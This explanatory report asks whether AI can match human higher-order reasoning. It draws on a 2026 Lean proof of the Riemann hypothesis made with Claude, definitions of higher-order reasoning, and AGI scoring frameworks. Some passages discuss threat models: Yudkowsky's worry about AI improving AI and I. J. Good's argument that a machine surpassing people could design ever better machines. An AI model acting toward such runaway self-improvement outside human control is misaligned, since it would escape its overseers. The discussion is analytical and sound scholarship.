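# Can AI match human higher-order reasoning, and is comparison with the rarest human reasoners a fair test?

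## The dispute and the argument in outline

Higher-order reasoning goes beyond applying a known rule. Common examples are seeing that two relations are alike, forming an explanation for something puzzling and checking one's own thinking for mistakes, though the term has several rival definitions. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists disagree over whether a machine could do these things as well as a person, how anyone would tell, and what people might lose if it could.

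By the end of 2026, the dispute is about machines that prove famous conjectures. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had worked out the proof with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and within a day the Lean and Mathlib communities had certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

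Researchers drew opposite lessons from the proof. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing advocate of AI safety, said that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a warning sign more often than any other challenge. In remarks that Mowshowitz (2026) reprints in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he expects the methods behind the proof to work on anything with a definite test, including making AI better at making AI. Gary Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the result amazing but doubted that it reaches so far. Alpöge guided the work for months, and he and Claude relied on Mathlib, a library of over two million lines of formal mathematics that has no counterpart in a field like medicine. Marcus compares the proof to the 1997 chess match in which the computer Deep Blue defeated Garry Kasparov, which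 in his view led to little else.

By Alpöge's own account, he guided the work, but Claude was more than a good tool. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that he chose the approach and steered towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. He said Claude then "far outpaced me" and supplied key steps in which he is not yet an expert.

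Other researchers doubt that such systems reason as people do, whatever they produce. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, describes AI as an "alien intelligence" with non-human mechanisms and thinks that science lacks adequate methods for measuring it. The psychologists Iris van Rooij and Olivia Guest, cited in the overview *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), call current systems "decoys" because researchers who treat them as models of the mind may mistake success at a task for human-like thinking. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede object to what AI produces, arguing that a proof should be something people can share, understand and learn from. That is a reasonable standard for mathematics, but failing to meet it is little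 evidence about the reasoning behind a proof, since a person could also write a correct proof that nobody else can follow.

### Terms

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. It writes by making one such prediction after another. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Researchers compare these systems using benchmarks, each of which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A score means little on its own, so researchers often compare it with a human baseline, the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same tasks.

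People cannot observe an ability directly, so they infer it from performance, in machines and in one another, and the inference can be wrong. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a widely used benchmark's questions on logical fallacies. The task is to name the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof, and the answer is "appeal to ignorance". Someone who has never met the term can hardly work it out, so a right answer is good evidence of memory but poor evidence of skill in logic.

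Test names make the mistake easier. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticised "wishful mnemonics", labels that describe what a program's makers hope it does. *Research Community Perspectives* (2025), a study of how AI researchers think about intelligence, links that criticism to the field's long habit of testing for "understanding" and "reasoning".

### The argument

The case for expecting machines to match human reasoning, and for worrying about it, has five steps:

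1. Human higher-order reasoning consists of identifiable abilities.
2. Each of these abilities can be built into a machine.
3. A machine with all of them reasons as well as a person.
4. The advantage that people now hold rests on that reasoning.
5. So a machine with all of these abilities would threaten that advantage.

The conclusion follows only if the premises are read fairly strictly. Premise 1 has to mean that the list is complete, because a machine with every ability on an incomplete list might still lack one that was left out. Premise 2 is about possibility, so a single working machine is enough to prove that an ability can be built, but even many failures don't prove that it can't. Premise 3 assumes that a machine with all the abilities can also combine them, yet a machine might explain well, draw analogies well and check its work well, and still use these abilities at the wrong times.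 It also matters whether the machine has each ability to a human degree.

The phrase "as well as a person" in premise 3 leaves open whether the machine works in the same way as a person. Much of the dispute over the Riemann proof is about method. The mathematician Eugenia Cheng, quoted in The Week's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, compared it to inventing a helicopter that can fly to the top of Everest, which would be a great achievement but nothing to do with mountaineering. Mitchell's alien intelligence might also reach the same results as people by a different method. Whether that difference preserves the human advantage depends on premise 4. The advantage is lost if it lay in being the only ones who could reach those results, but not if it lay in how people reach them.

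The thought behind premise 4 is old. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Alan Turing (1950), the British mathematician who helped to found computer science, wrote that people like to believe they are superior to the rest of creation, and that intellectual people are especially likely to base this belief on the power of thinking. He noticed that some of them reject thinking machines because the consequences would be too dreadful. He thought they needed consolation more than refutation, and he was right that disliking step 5 is no evidence against the first four steps.

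Live Science's opinion piece *An Anthropic mathematician claims to have proven the Riemann hypothesis* instead places the human advantage in judging which questions and answers matter, now that machines can produce proofs in bulk. A defender of the argument would answer that this judgment belongs on the list in premise 1, and would ask why premise 2 should fail for it in particular.

The best-known argument that AI's abilities could make it a threat comes from I. J. Good, a colleague of Turing, in a 1965 passage that Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) quote in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The machine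 in premise 3 only matches human reasoners, so Good's argument doesn't by itself show that it would be dangerous.

On the other hand, step 5 could be true even if premises 1 and 3 are false. Yudkowsky's worry requires only that AI be very good at whatever can be tested, not that it have every human ability. Chilson and Schwitzgebel borrow the philosopher Susan Schneider's idea of a "savant" system, which is far better than people in some domains and far worse in others. Such a system might be a threat without ever having matched people in every domain. Refuting the argument therefore would not show that people have nothing to fear.

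### The counterargument

The main reply leaves open whether machines can reason. Its supporters point out that premise 1 lacks an agreed list of abilities and that premise 3 lacks an agreed measure of how well a human or machine reasons. They also note that "a person" may mean anyone from the median adult to Albert Einstein.

The first problem with the list is deciding what belongs on it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel, who write about intelligence as a whole, use the example of vision. Making out objects in a cluttered room takes very complex processing and looks like a mark of intelligence, yet it is far from clear that it belongs in the same category as solving verbal puzzles. Excluding vision leaves out a large part of human cognition, but including it makes the category something theorists have assembled, which other theorists could assemble differently. Anyone who lists the parts of reasoning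 faces the same choice.

Even if everyone accepted one list of abilities, somebody would still have to score each ability, decide how much it counts and combine the results. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that for any formula for doing this, another that is about as plausible will give a very different result. Suppose, for example, that a machine scores 95 on formal proof and 40 on everyday planning, while a person scores 50 and 80. With equal weights, the machine has the higher total, 67.5 to 65. With the same scores but planning weighted at 60 per cent and proof at 40, the person has the higher total, 68 to 62.

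Real profiles are uneven in this way. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026), reasoning models matched everyday inference almost perfectly where it agrees with textbook logic, but much less well where the two differ. Chilson and Schwitzgebel note that people pick up language easily and find abstract logic hard. A test of formal logic and a test of ordinary conversation could therefore rank the same machine and the same person in opposite orders.

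The lack of a measure also matters for a contract between Microsoft and OpenAI. Under their October 2025 agreement, an expert panel was to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as able as people across most cognitive tasks. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* asked how the panel would decide.

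Definitions also differ on what counts as matching "a person". Good's definition uses the cleverest people alive as the standard, while the standard view that Schneider describes requires only a machine that nobody could tell from a normal human on ordinary tasks. How much this matters depends on how far apart people are. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) sets out the view that the distance is trivial, because an average person and Einstein are almost the same in number of neurons or in evolutionary work, and the gap between a mouse and a chimpanzee is far larger. Measured by achievements in physics, however, hardly anyone comes near Einstein. A machine that reached the level of the average person would be almost level with Einstein on the first scale but might have most of the distance still to go on the second.

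None of this refutes the argument, because premise 3 could be true even if nobody can show it. The missing list and measure are also a problem for the sceptic, since someone who cannot say what it would take to match a person cannot say that machines have failed to do it. Some researchers hold that AI has already reached human level and others that it is nowhere near, but neither group has the measure it needs to support its claim.

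The report tests the premises roughly in order. The next section, on what "higher-order reasoning" means, covers premise 1. The section on whether machines can have these abilities in principle covers premise 2, and the section on how AI systems are trained to reason adds evidence from existing machines. Five sections cover premise 3. Two of them deal with measurement: what a test score shows about a machine, and how well people reason. The other three deal with "a person": which people "human level" refers to, the Einstein test (training an AI only on what was known before a great discovery, to see whether it makes the discovery), and comparison with the rarest reasoners. The section on whether matching human reasoning would end human advantage covers premise 4 and the step to 5.

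### Turing on what machines will never do

Turing described an early form of the sceptical argument, which he called "arguments from various disabilities". The sceptic grants that machines can do everything mentioned so far but says that no machine will ever do X. Turing's examples of X included having a sense of humour, enjoying strawberries and cream, learning from experience, being the subject of its own thought and doing something really new.

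Turing's general reply was that people seldom support these claims and mostly generalise from the machines they have seen. Those machines were ugly, each served one narrow purpose, and their behaviour varied little, so people naturally concluded that all machines must be like that. Turing compared this to English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. The sample was too small, and many of the machines' limits came from their very small storage capacity, which engineers could increase.

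He also addressed some of the Xs individually. A machine solving an equation has, in an ordinary sense, the equation as its subject matter, and one that helps to write its own programs or predicts the effect of changes to its own structure has itself as its subject matter. This is a thin version of metacognition (the knowledge, monitoring and control of one's own thinking), and a critic could fairly ask for more.

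On novelty, Turing responded to Ada Lovelace, who wrote in 1843 that Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a design for a mechanical computer, had no pretensions to originate anything. Turing thought her evidence gave her no reason to believe it could, which falls short of proving that no machine could. He answered the claim that machines never do anything really new by asking who can be certain that their own original work did not grow from a seed planted by teaching, which suggests that people might fail this standard too.

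Turing expected the argument to continue even after machines succeeded. He thought that critics who saw a machine do a given task, and learned how it worked, would find the method rather base because it was mechanical. Something like this has happened repeatedly. Chilson and Schwitzgebel recall that people considered mastery of chess a pinnacle of human intellect until machines achieved it.

That history may reflect bad faith, or people learning that chess was a poor sign of the wider ability they had cared about. The second reading is sometimes correct, and the Riemann hypothesis may become a test of it. Understanding AI's article *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who explained in March 2026 that mathematicians prize the problem partly because they are fairly sure that solving it takes a new type of mathematics or a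 new connection between distant areas. Marcus, writing two days after the proof, had heard of no new techniques or concepts in it. If readers of its 17 million lines find some, the problem was a good sign of originality. Otherwise, critics will have a reason to lower their opinion of the problem as a test.

Turing's reply removes a bad reason for rejecting premise 2 but gives no reason to accept it for any particular X. Machines have done many things that critics said they never would, but inferring that they will do all the rest also generalises from a limited sample. Turing took his examples of X from critics, and they ranged from enjoying strawberries and cream to originality. A machine could do everything on such a list without anyone knowing whether it had all the relevant abilities.

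## What "higher-order reasoning" means and what a full set would contain

Premise 1 of the argument is that human higher-order reasoning consists of identifiable abilities. "Higher-order" implies a lower level, and the fields that use the term disagree about what that level is. In education, the lower level is recall. For psychologists who compare people with other animals, it is noticing a simple relation between two objects. For those who study metacognition, it is the thinking that a person reflects on. A machine could have higher-order reasoning in one of these senses and lack it in the others.

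### The educational sense

In 1956 the educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom and a group of university examiners published a taxonomy of learning goals with six levels. The lowest, knowledge, mostly means recalling facts. The next levels are comprehension, application (using a known method on a new case), analysis (working out the parts of something and how they fit together), synthesis (combining parts into something new) and evaluation (judging something against criteria). *Higher Order Thinking Skills and Mathematics Education* (1986) counts the top three levels as higher-order, which is a common convention. Because this convention excludes application, it is close to the rough idea of higher-order reasoning as going beyond a known rule.

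Whether a task requires higher-order reasoning depends on what the student has already learned. A student can answer a seemingly higher-order question such as "Analyse this poem" from memory if their teacher analysed the same poem last week. A language model can do the same if its training data included an analysis of the poem.

Lauren Resnick, an American psychologist, thought that the notion resists exact definition. In *Education and Learning to Think* (1987) she argued that people can still recognise higher-order thinking when it occurs, and she listed nine features that mark it:

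- Nobody can fully specify the path in advance.
- The whole path is hard to see from any single point of view.
- There are often several solutions, each with costs and benefits.
- It takes nuanced judgment and interpretation.
- Several criteria apply, and they sometimes conflict.
- The thinker doesn't know everything that bears on the task.
- The thinker regulates the process, without someone else directing every step.
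- The thinker finds structure in apparent disorder.
- It takes considerable mental effort.

Resnick gave no rule for how many of these features a piece of thinking needs to count as higher-order. This matters little in a classroom, where teachers mostly agree about clear cases, but it matters more in a dispute about machines, where the two sides judge the same performance differently. Effort is also an odd requirement for a machine, and even for an expert. A chess master is not a worse reasoner for seeing at once a move that would take a beginner an hour to find.

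Other educational lists are broader. King, Goodson and Rohani's *Higher Order Thinking Skills* includes critical, logical, reflective, metacognitive and creative thinking, which people use when they meet unfamiliar problems, uncertainties or dilemmas. *Definition and Assessment of the Higher-Order Cognitive Skills*, from NARST, an association for research on science teaching, describes reasoning as "rule based information processing". Resnick's first feature is that no rule fixes the path, so the meanings of "higher-order" and "reasoning" can conflict even within one field.

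### Relations between relations

*Darwin's mistake* (Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli, 2008) uses the term much more narrowly, to mean reasoning about relations between relations. It argues that this ability makes human minds different in kind from those of other animals, whereas Charles Darwin held that they differ only in degree.

"Same" is a relation between two objects. If someone sees the pair AA and has to choose whether BB or AC matches it, they could choose AC because it shares a letter with AA, or BB because its two letters are the same as each other, like those in AA. Choosing BB for that reason means comparing two relations, which is a step above comparing two objects. Larger analogies have the same structure. Someone who compares an army's supply lines to the body's arteries is matching how each carries things to where they are needed, since the objects have almost nothing in common.

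*Darwin's mistake* compares human and animal minds with what the computer scientist Allen Newell called a physical symbol system, a device that stores symbols and builds structures out of them by rule. Penn and colleagues argue that people come much closer to such a system than other animals do. An ordinary computer is a physical symbol system, so this ability may separate people from other animals but not from machines.

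Some of the evidence comes from the trap-tube task, in which an animal must get food out of a tube without dropping it into a hole. Penn (2011) notes that rooks learned to solve such problems much faster than chimpanzees but that their success didn't transfer. He concludes that animals learn the visible relations a task requires, and that only people reason about hidden causes, such as gravity, that apply across very different tasks. The failure to transfer is reasonable evidence for this, but an animal might also fail because a new apparatus distracts or frightens it.

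Bownds (2008), in *Discontinuity between human and nonhuman minds?*, describes the published responses to the claim as mainly vigorous opposition, with several commentators pointing to flexible use of relations by dolphins and birds. Hallinan and Kuhlmeier (2008) observe that human infants have many of the same shortcomings, so someone who had studied only children under two would see no break between human and nonhuman minds. Infants outgrow those shortcomings, which raises the question of how they do so.

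Gentner and Christie (2008) accept that the ability to relate relations to one another is a defining feature of human thought, but they give equal weight to language and other symbol systems, which let people express and retain relations. If they are right, part of this ability comes from symbol systems that people learn from one another. Language models also learn from language, which makes it less surprising that they can acquire some of the ability.

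### Thinking about one's own mind and other people's

In metacognition, the lower level is thinking itself. The psychologist John Flavell introduced the term in the early 1970s. Georghiades (2004) quotes his definition, "knowledge and cognition about cognitive phenomena," and adds that many others followed, often with different emphases.

Flavell's 1979 article *Metacognition and cognitive monitoring* divides metacognition into knowledge and experiences. Metacognitive knowledge consists of beliefs about tasks, strategies, and oneself and other people as thinkers. For example, a person may know that she forgets names and that repeating them helps. Metacognitive experiences are conscious experiences during thinking, often about how well it is going, such as the feeling that a paragraph she has just read made no sense.

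Flavell's wording makes it hard to say that a machine has metacognitive experiences unless it is conscious, which is a separate question. Later researchers often speak of monitoring, which they can test by observing behaviour. One test is calibration, which a system could pass whether or not it felt anything. If a person or machine claims to be 80 per cent sure of each of a hundred answers, about 80 should be right.

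Theory of mind is the ability to reason about mental states, and it has its own orders. "Mary thinks the shop is open" is first-order, "John thinks that Mary thinks the shop is open" is second-order, and the nesting can continue. In 1985 the psychologists Josef Perner and Heinz Wimmer told children a story in which John and Mary each learn that an ice-cream van has moved, but John doesn't know that Mary has found out. At about six or seven, children started to say correctly where John thinks Mary will go, a few years after they could reason about a single mistaken belief.

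Order is easy to define here as the number of minds nested inside one another. But each extra level repeats the same operation, so someone who fails at the fifth level may have lacked memory rather than insight. A machine that can track ten levels has outdone people on this measure without doing a different kind of reasoning.

### Abduction

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce described abduction as the inference that introduces a new idea. In lectures in 1903, he set it out in three steps: someone observes a surprising fact; the fact would be expected if a certain hypothesis were true; so there is reason to suspect that the hypothesis is true. For example, if a street is wet under a clear sky, a burst pipe would explain it, so there is reason to suspect a burst pipe.

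Peirce had earlier used a bag of beans to distinguish abduction from deduction and induction. If all the beans in a bag are white and a handful comes from the bag, it follows by deduction that the handful is white. If a handful comes from the bag and is white, induction suggests that all the beans in the bag are white. If all the beans in the bag are white and we find a white handful on a table, abduction suggests that the handful came from the bag. Deduction guarantees a true conclusion when its premises are true, but induction and abduction can be wrong even then. Abduction is the only one of the three that proposes an unseen cause or origin for what someone has found.

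The philosopher Harry Frankfurt pointed out in 1958 that the hypothesis already appears in the second of Peirce's three steps, so the scheme explains how someone comes to take a hypothesis seriously, but not how they thought of it. A test that asks for the best of four explanations measures only the ability to judge hypotheses. A great scientific discovery usually requires inventing them too, so a high score on such a test would be little evidence of whether a machine could make one.

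### Why higher-order logic is something else

Logicians use "higher-order" to describe formal languages. First-order logic can generalise over objects, as in "every number has a successor". Second-order logic can also generalise over properties of objects. The principle of mathematical induction is second-order because it applies to any property: if zero has the property, and the successor of every number with the property also has it, then every number has it. Logics above second order can also generalise over properties of properties.

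A statement's order doesn't depend on how hard it was to think of or whether anyone reflected on it. Lean, the language in which Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, allows statements about all properties, so its checker handles higher-order logic, but it does so only by applying fixed, known rules. A doctor who thinks of a new explanation for a set of symptoms may be able to write it in first-order logic. The language of the Riemann proof is therefore no evidence either way about the reasoning that produced it.

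### Three test cases

Three small tasks bring out how far the senses differ.

The first task is a routine proof that 10,007 is a prime number. Any number that isn't prime has a prime factor no larger than its square root. The square root of 10,007 is just over 100, so it is enough to check that none of the 25 primes below 100 divides 10,007 exactly. The second is a one-step analogy, matching AA to BB. In the third, someone asks which of two drugs cured a patient, and a doctor notices that the patient recovered before taking either.

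| Sense of "higher-order" | Proof by 25 divisions | Matching AA to BB | Noticing the bad question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom's upper levels | No, it is application | Arguably, as a small piece of analysis | Yes, it is evaluation |
| Resnick's features | Almost none, apart from effort | Few | Many |
| Relations between relations | No | Yes | Not necessarily |
| Metacognition | Only if the solver monitors the work | No | Yes, if it draws on knowledge about tasks |
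| Nested minds | No | No | Only if the doctor considers what the asker thinks others believe |
| Abduction | No | No | Only in explaining how the mistake arose |

The analogy is the clearest case of higher-order reasoning for Penn and colleagues, but it has few of the features on Resnick's list because it takes one quick step and has one right answer. The bad question has many of those features, but it needn't involve relating relations. The proof is the longest of the three tasks and the weakest example of higher-order reasoning, so length and tedium are poor signs of it.

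The same proof could take some insight from someone who had never met the method, because they would have to realise that it is safe to stop at the square root. Their finished page would be identical. Conversely, if a medical school drilled its students to check the dates in every question about a cure, noticing the bad question would be routine for them. Whether reasoning is higher-order depends on how a particular solver reached the answer, but a test usually records only the answer.

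The different senses of "higher-order reasoning" are easy to confuse because they share a name. Reynolds (2026) warns in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* that two studies may both use a phrase such as "legal reasoning" but measure different things, so that combining their results supports no broader claim. Likewise, high scores on nested beliefs and on matching relations are separate findings, and neither shows that the machine would notice a bad question.

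### Ten domains from intelligence testing

A defender of premise 1 can drop the label "higher-order reasoning" and list the abilities instead. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To make this measurable, they use Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. Psychologists developed the theory over decades by giving people many mental tests and looking for groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. It has general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as fluid reasoning below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom.

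Hendrycks and colleagues derive ten domains from the broad abilities and give each a weight of 10 per cent. They scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025:

| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
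| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

On-the-spot reasoning means solving new problems without relying only on habits or methods learned earlier, which is close to the rough definition of higher-order reasoning. It is worth ten points, with four for induction, two each for deduction and theory of mind, and one each for planning and adaptation. Adaptation means working out an unstated rule from feedback, as in a card game where the player learns only whether each move was right. GPT-5 earned full marks for deduction, theory of mind and planning, half marks for induction, and none for adaptation.

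The induction score, which counts as reasoning, may partly measure visual perception. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) reports that models did worse than most people on Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which the solver works out the missing piece of a pattern of shapes. Given the same problems as text, the best models scored 15 to 40 points higher and beat most people. Khoja, one of the definition's 33 authors, and Hiscott conclude that the remaining obstacle is probably perception.

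The scores are also old. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and in August 2026 Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models on their website. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, from November 2026, still uses the original figures. In a 2025 essay with Hiscott, Khoja estimated a 50 per cent chance that a company will release a model scoring above 95 by the end of 2028, and an 80 per cent chance by the end of 2030. He wrote in a later note on the essay that newer models had made him more confident in that forecast. The score of 57 therefore describes one model from 2025 and is a poor guide to the systems of December 2026.

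The definition specifies tasks and lets the grader choose the best tests available, so anyone could produce a newer score. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that different people may arrive at different scores. Letting graders choose the tests makes the definition harder to game than a fixed set of questions, but a rise of a few points from one model to another might come from a change of grader.

Memory scores can depend heavily on the grader. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd expects GPT-5.4 to do better than GPT-5, especially on memory, when it runs inside software that lets it work as an agent. Such software can give a model notes or files to consult later. Hendrycks and colleagues regard some of these setups as "capability contortions", which use a strength in one area to hide a weakness in another. They count a long context window (the amount of text that a model can consider at once)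 as working memory, even when it makes up for missing long-term storage. A strict grader and a lenient one could disagree about the same agent by most of the ten points.

The theory also has a gap because psychologists found these abilities by measuring differences between people. If healthy adults are all about equally good at something, their scores barely vary and the method has little to detect. The theory could therefore miss an ability that everyone shares but a machine lacks.

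### Ten faculties from cognitive science

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Google DeepMind, draws on more kinds of evidence, including laboratory experiments, brain imaging and studies of patients. It proposes eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions (including planning and resisting habit). It adds problem solving and social cognition as composites that each draw on several of these.

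They define reasoning as drawing valid conclusions by applying logical principles, or drawing inferences, and divide it into five types:

- Deductive reasoning reaches a conclusion that is certain if the premises are true.
- Inductive reasoning goes from particular observations to a general conclusion that is only probable.
- Abductive reasoning infers the best or most likely explanation, and involves generating new hypotheses.
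- Analogical reasoning finds similarities between situations and uses what someone knows about one to draw conclusions about the other.
- Mathematical reasoning performs calculations and other mathematical operations, including basic arithmetic and algebra.

The last type fits poorly with the others, because adding two long numbers is clearly a case of following a known rule. So not everything under "reasoning" is higher-order in the rough sense, and some higher-order abilities fall under other faculties. Metacognition is a separate faculty with three parts: knowledge of one's own thinking, monitoring (which covers calibration and noticing errors), and control, such as changing strategy after a mistake. Theory of mind comes under social cognition, and generating new scientific hypotheses comes under problem solving. Burnell and colleagues use "higher-order" in defining executive functions,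 where it means regulating other thoughts and actions.

Burnell and colleagues say that their taxonomy concerns what a system can accomplish, not how. Yet they also say that automatic pattern matching would not typically count as reasoning, which is a condition on how a system works. A critic who thinks language models only match patterns could therefore accept every test result and still deny that the models reason. To avoid this, Burnell and colleagues would have to drop the condition or find a test that pattern matching cannot pass.

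Burnell and colleagues leave creativity out of the ten. They explain that people often take a creative product to be both new and of high quality, but that quality is subjective and varies between fields, especially when a product has entirely new features. They add that novelty and quality may simply be general features of intelligent behaviour. They prefer to test processes that contribute to creativity, such as cognitive flexibility, world knowledge and problem solving.

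*AGC-Bench* (2026) shows that researchers can score part of creativity. Its human comparison covers 201 people and 80 language models on tasks such as finding unusual uses for objects, completing metaphors and writing short stories. Software rates the answers for novelty and diversity. A filter removes off-task answers, but neither rating measures how good the remaining answers are. The comparison therefore covers the half of creativity that is easier to score and does not answer the objection about quality.

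### What the two lists leave out

The lists agree on a fair amount. Both include deduction, induction, mathematics, planning and theory of mind, though under different headings. That is some support for premise 1, because two teams that started from different kinds of evidence found many of the same abilities. The support is limited, since both teams drew on the same discipline and the DeepMind researchers knew the earlier list. They also differ a good deal:

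| Ability | Ten domains (2025) | Ten faculties (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Abduction | Not named | A type of reasoning |
| Analogy | Not named, though some induction tests need it | A type of reasoning |
| Metacognition | Not named, though avoiding invented facts tests part of it | A separate faculty |
| Creativity | Not named, though producing ideas counts as memory retrieval | Left out, with some of its components included |
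| Speed | A full domain | Left out, but measured separately |
| Control of movement | Left out | Part of generation |

The 2025 list's most serious omissions for higher-order reasoning are abduction, which means finding an explanation for a surprising fact, and metacognition, which includes judging how sure to be of that explanation. A model could in principle score 100 without being tested on either.

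Researchers sometimes classify similar tasks under different abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues ask a model to list as many uses of a pencil as possible and count the result as fluent retrieval from memory. *AGC-Bench* uses a very similar task to measure creativity. A model might give the same answer in both cases, and we couldn't tell from the answer whether it had remembered the uses or thought of them.

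Burnell and colleagues do not count speed as a faculty because it depends partly on hardware and networks. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out movement and touch because they want to measure the mind, not the quality of its sensors and limbs. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* counts sixteen broad abilities in one version of the underlying theory and notes that the 2025 list excludes six physical or sensory ones, including smell and touch.

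*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) starts from the same theory but makes nearly the opposite choice. It keeps only five domains. The average of the four cognitive domains makes up half the total score, and sensorimotor ability makes up the other half. A system with perfect cognitive scores but no ability to sense or move would get 50 out of 100. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) makes the general point that psychologists developed the theory without AI in mind, and that the people who apply it to AI choose how to adapt the tests and weight the results. The evidence for the theory doesn't show whether those choices are sound.

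Neither list names the ability to notice a badly framed question. This ability may not need its own entry, since it plausibly combines knowledge of the subject with monitoring and a little deduction. But a list without it is complete only if the system combines those abilities at the right moment, which is the assumption in premise 3. Burnell and colleagues partly test whether systems can combine abilities, using two composite faculties. They also call the taxonomy a starting point and expect AI systems to develop abilities that don't fit it.

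Naming an ability is also easier than testing for it. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026), which announced the taxonomy, listed the five faculties with the greatest shortage of tests: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. DeepMind offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests. The five include thinking about one's own mind and thinking about other people's, which are two of the main senses of "higher-order".

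### How the weighting decides the verdict

Changing the weights can reverse a close ranking, but changing the kind of average can have a much larger effect. A system that scores 100 in nine domains and 0 in the tenth has an arithmetic mean of 90. Its geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, is 0 because a single zero makes the product zero.

| Score in the tenth domain, with 100 in the others | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
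|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 0 |
| 1 | 90.1 | 63.1 |
| 10 | 91 | 79.4 |
| 50 | 95 | 93.3 |

With the arithmetic mean, a one-point gain in any domain raises the overall score by the same amount. With the geometric mean, the first point in the weakest domain raises the overall score by 63 points, and later points add much less. The two methods give nearly the same score to a system with one moderate weakness, but very different scores to a system that lacks an ability altogether.

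Hendrycks and colleagues use the arithmetic mean, but they warn that a model with a total of 90 and zero for long-term memory storage would have a form of amnesia that severely limited it. They recommend reporting all ten scores. A system that scored zero for on-the-spot reasoning instead, and so could not solve any new problem, could also total 90 per cent on a scale that is supposed to end at human-level intelligence.

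Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes to make the choice of rule explicit. His formula covers a whole family of averages:

M(p) = [(s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n]^(1/p)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores, and p controls how much a high score can make up for a low one. The formula gives the arithmetic mean when p is 1 and approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0. Lowering p further gives weak scores more weight, until only the weakest domain counts. Fourati reports that GPT-5 scores 58 by the arithmetic mean and 16 by the geometric mean.

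GPT-5 scores zero for memory storage, so its geometric mean should strictly be 0. Fourati gets 16 because he replaces zeros with a tiny positive number to keep the mean from being 0, and the result depends heavily on that number. In the example of nine perfect scores and one zero, replacing the zero with 0.01 gives a geometric mean of about 40, while replacing it with 0.000001 gives about 16, even though nobody could tell those two levels of ability apart in a test.

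Fourati prefers to average the results for all values of p from −1 to 1, which gives 7 for GPT-4 and 24 for GPT-5. He defends this measure by noting that the figures are close to the models' scores on some hard reasoning benchmarks. GPT-5 scored about 10 to 18 per cent on one set of abstract puzzles, depending on the version. A match between two models and a few benchmarks is weak support, because a percentage score on puzzles and a percentage of human intelligence are not in the same units, and a harder or easier set of puzzles would have matched a different average.

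His better argument is that abilities depend on one another. Reasoning needs working memory, and lasting learning needs long-term storage, so a severe weakness in one ability can hold back the rest. Hendrycks and colleagues make a similar point using the example of an engine that is only as good as its worst part.

Neither rule fits people neatly. A mathematician who has been deaf from birth might score zero for auditory processing, which would make her geometric mean zero even if she had full marks in the other nine domains. It would be absurd to conclude that she couldn't reason. Henry Molaison, whose case the surgeon William Scoville and the psychologist Brenda Milner described in 1957, could form almost no lasting new memories after a brain operation but still scored above average on an intelligence test. His reasoning survived, but he needed other people's care for the rest of his life,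 so whether memory storage is indispensable depends on whether the question is about reasoning or about living independently.

Even "equal weights" can mean different things. *EvalResearchBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, has fourteen targets divided unevenly among three domains. If every target counts equally, the model Grok beats the model Astra by 22.18 to 21.35. If every domain counts equally, the same results put Astra ahead by 25.20 to 21.14.

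Burnell and colleagues propose to place a system's result for each of ten faculties within the range of human results, and to report the ten positions as a profile instead of a single total. The profile would show when a system is strong in nine faculties but has a gap in the tenth. They would expect such a system to fail at some tasks that most people can do.

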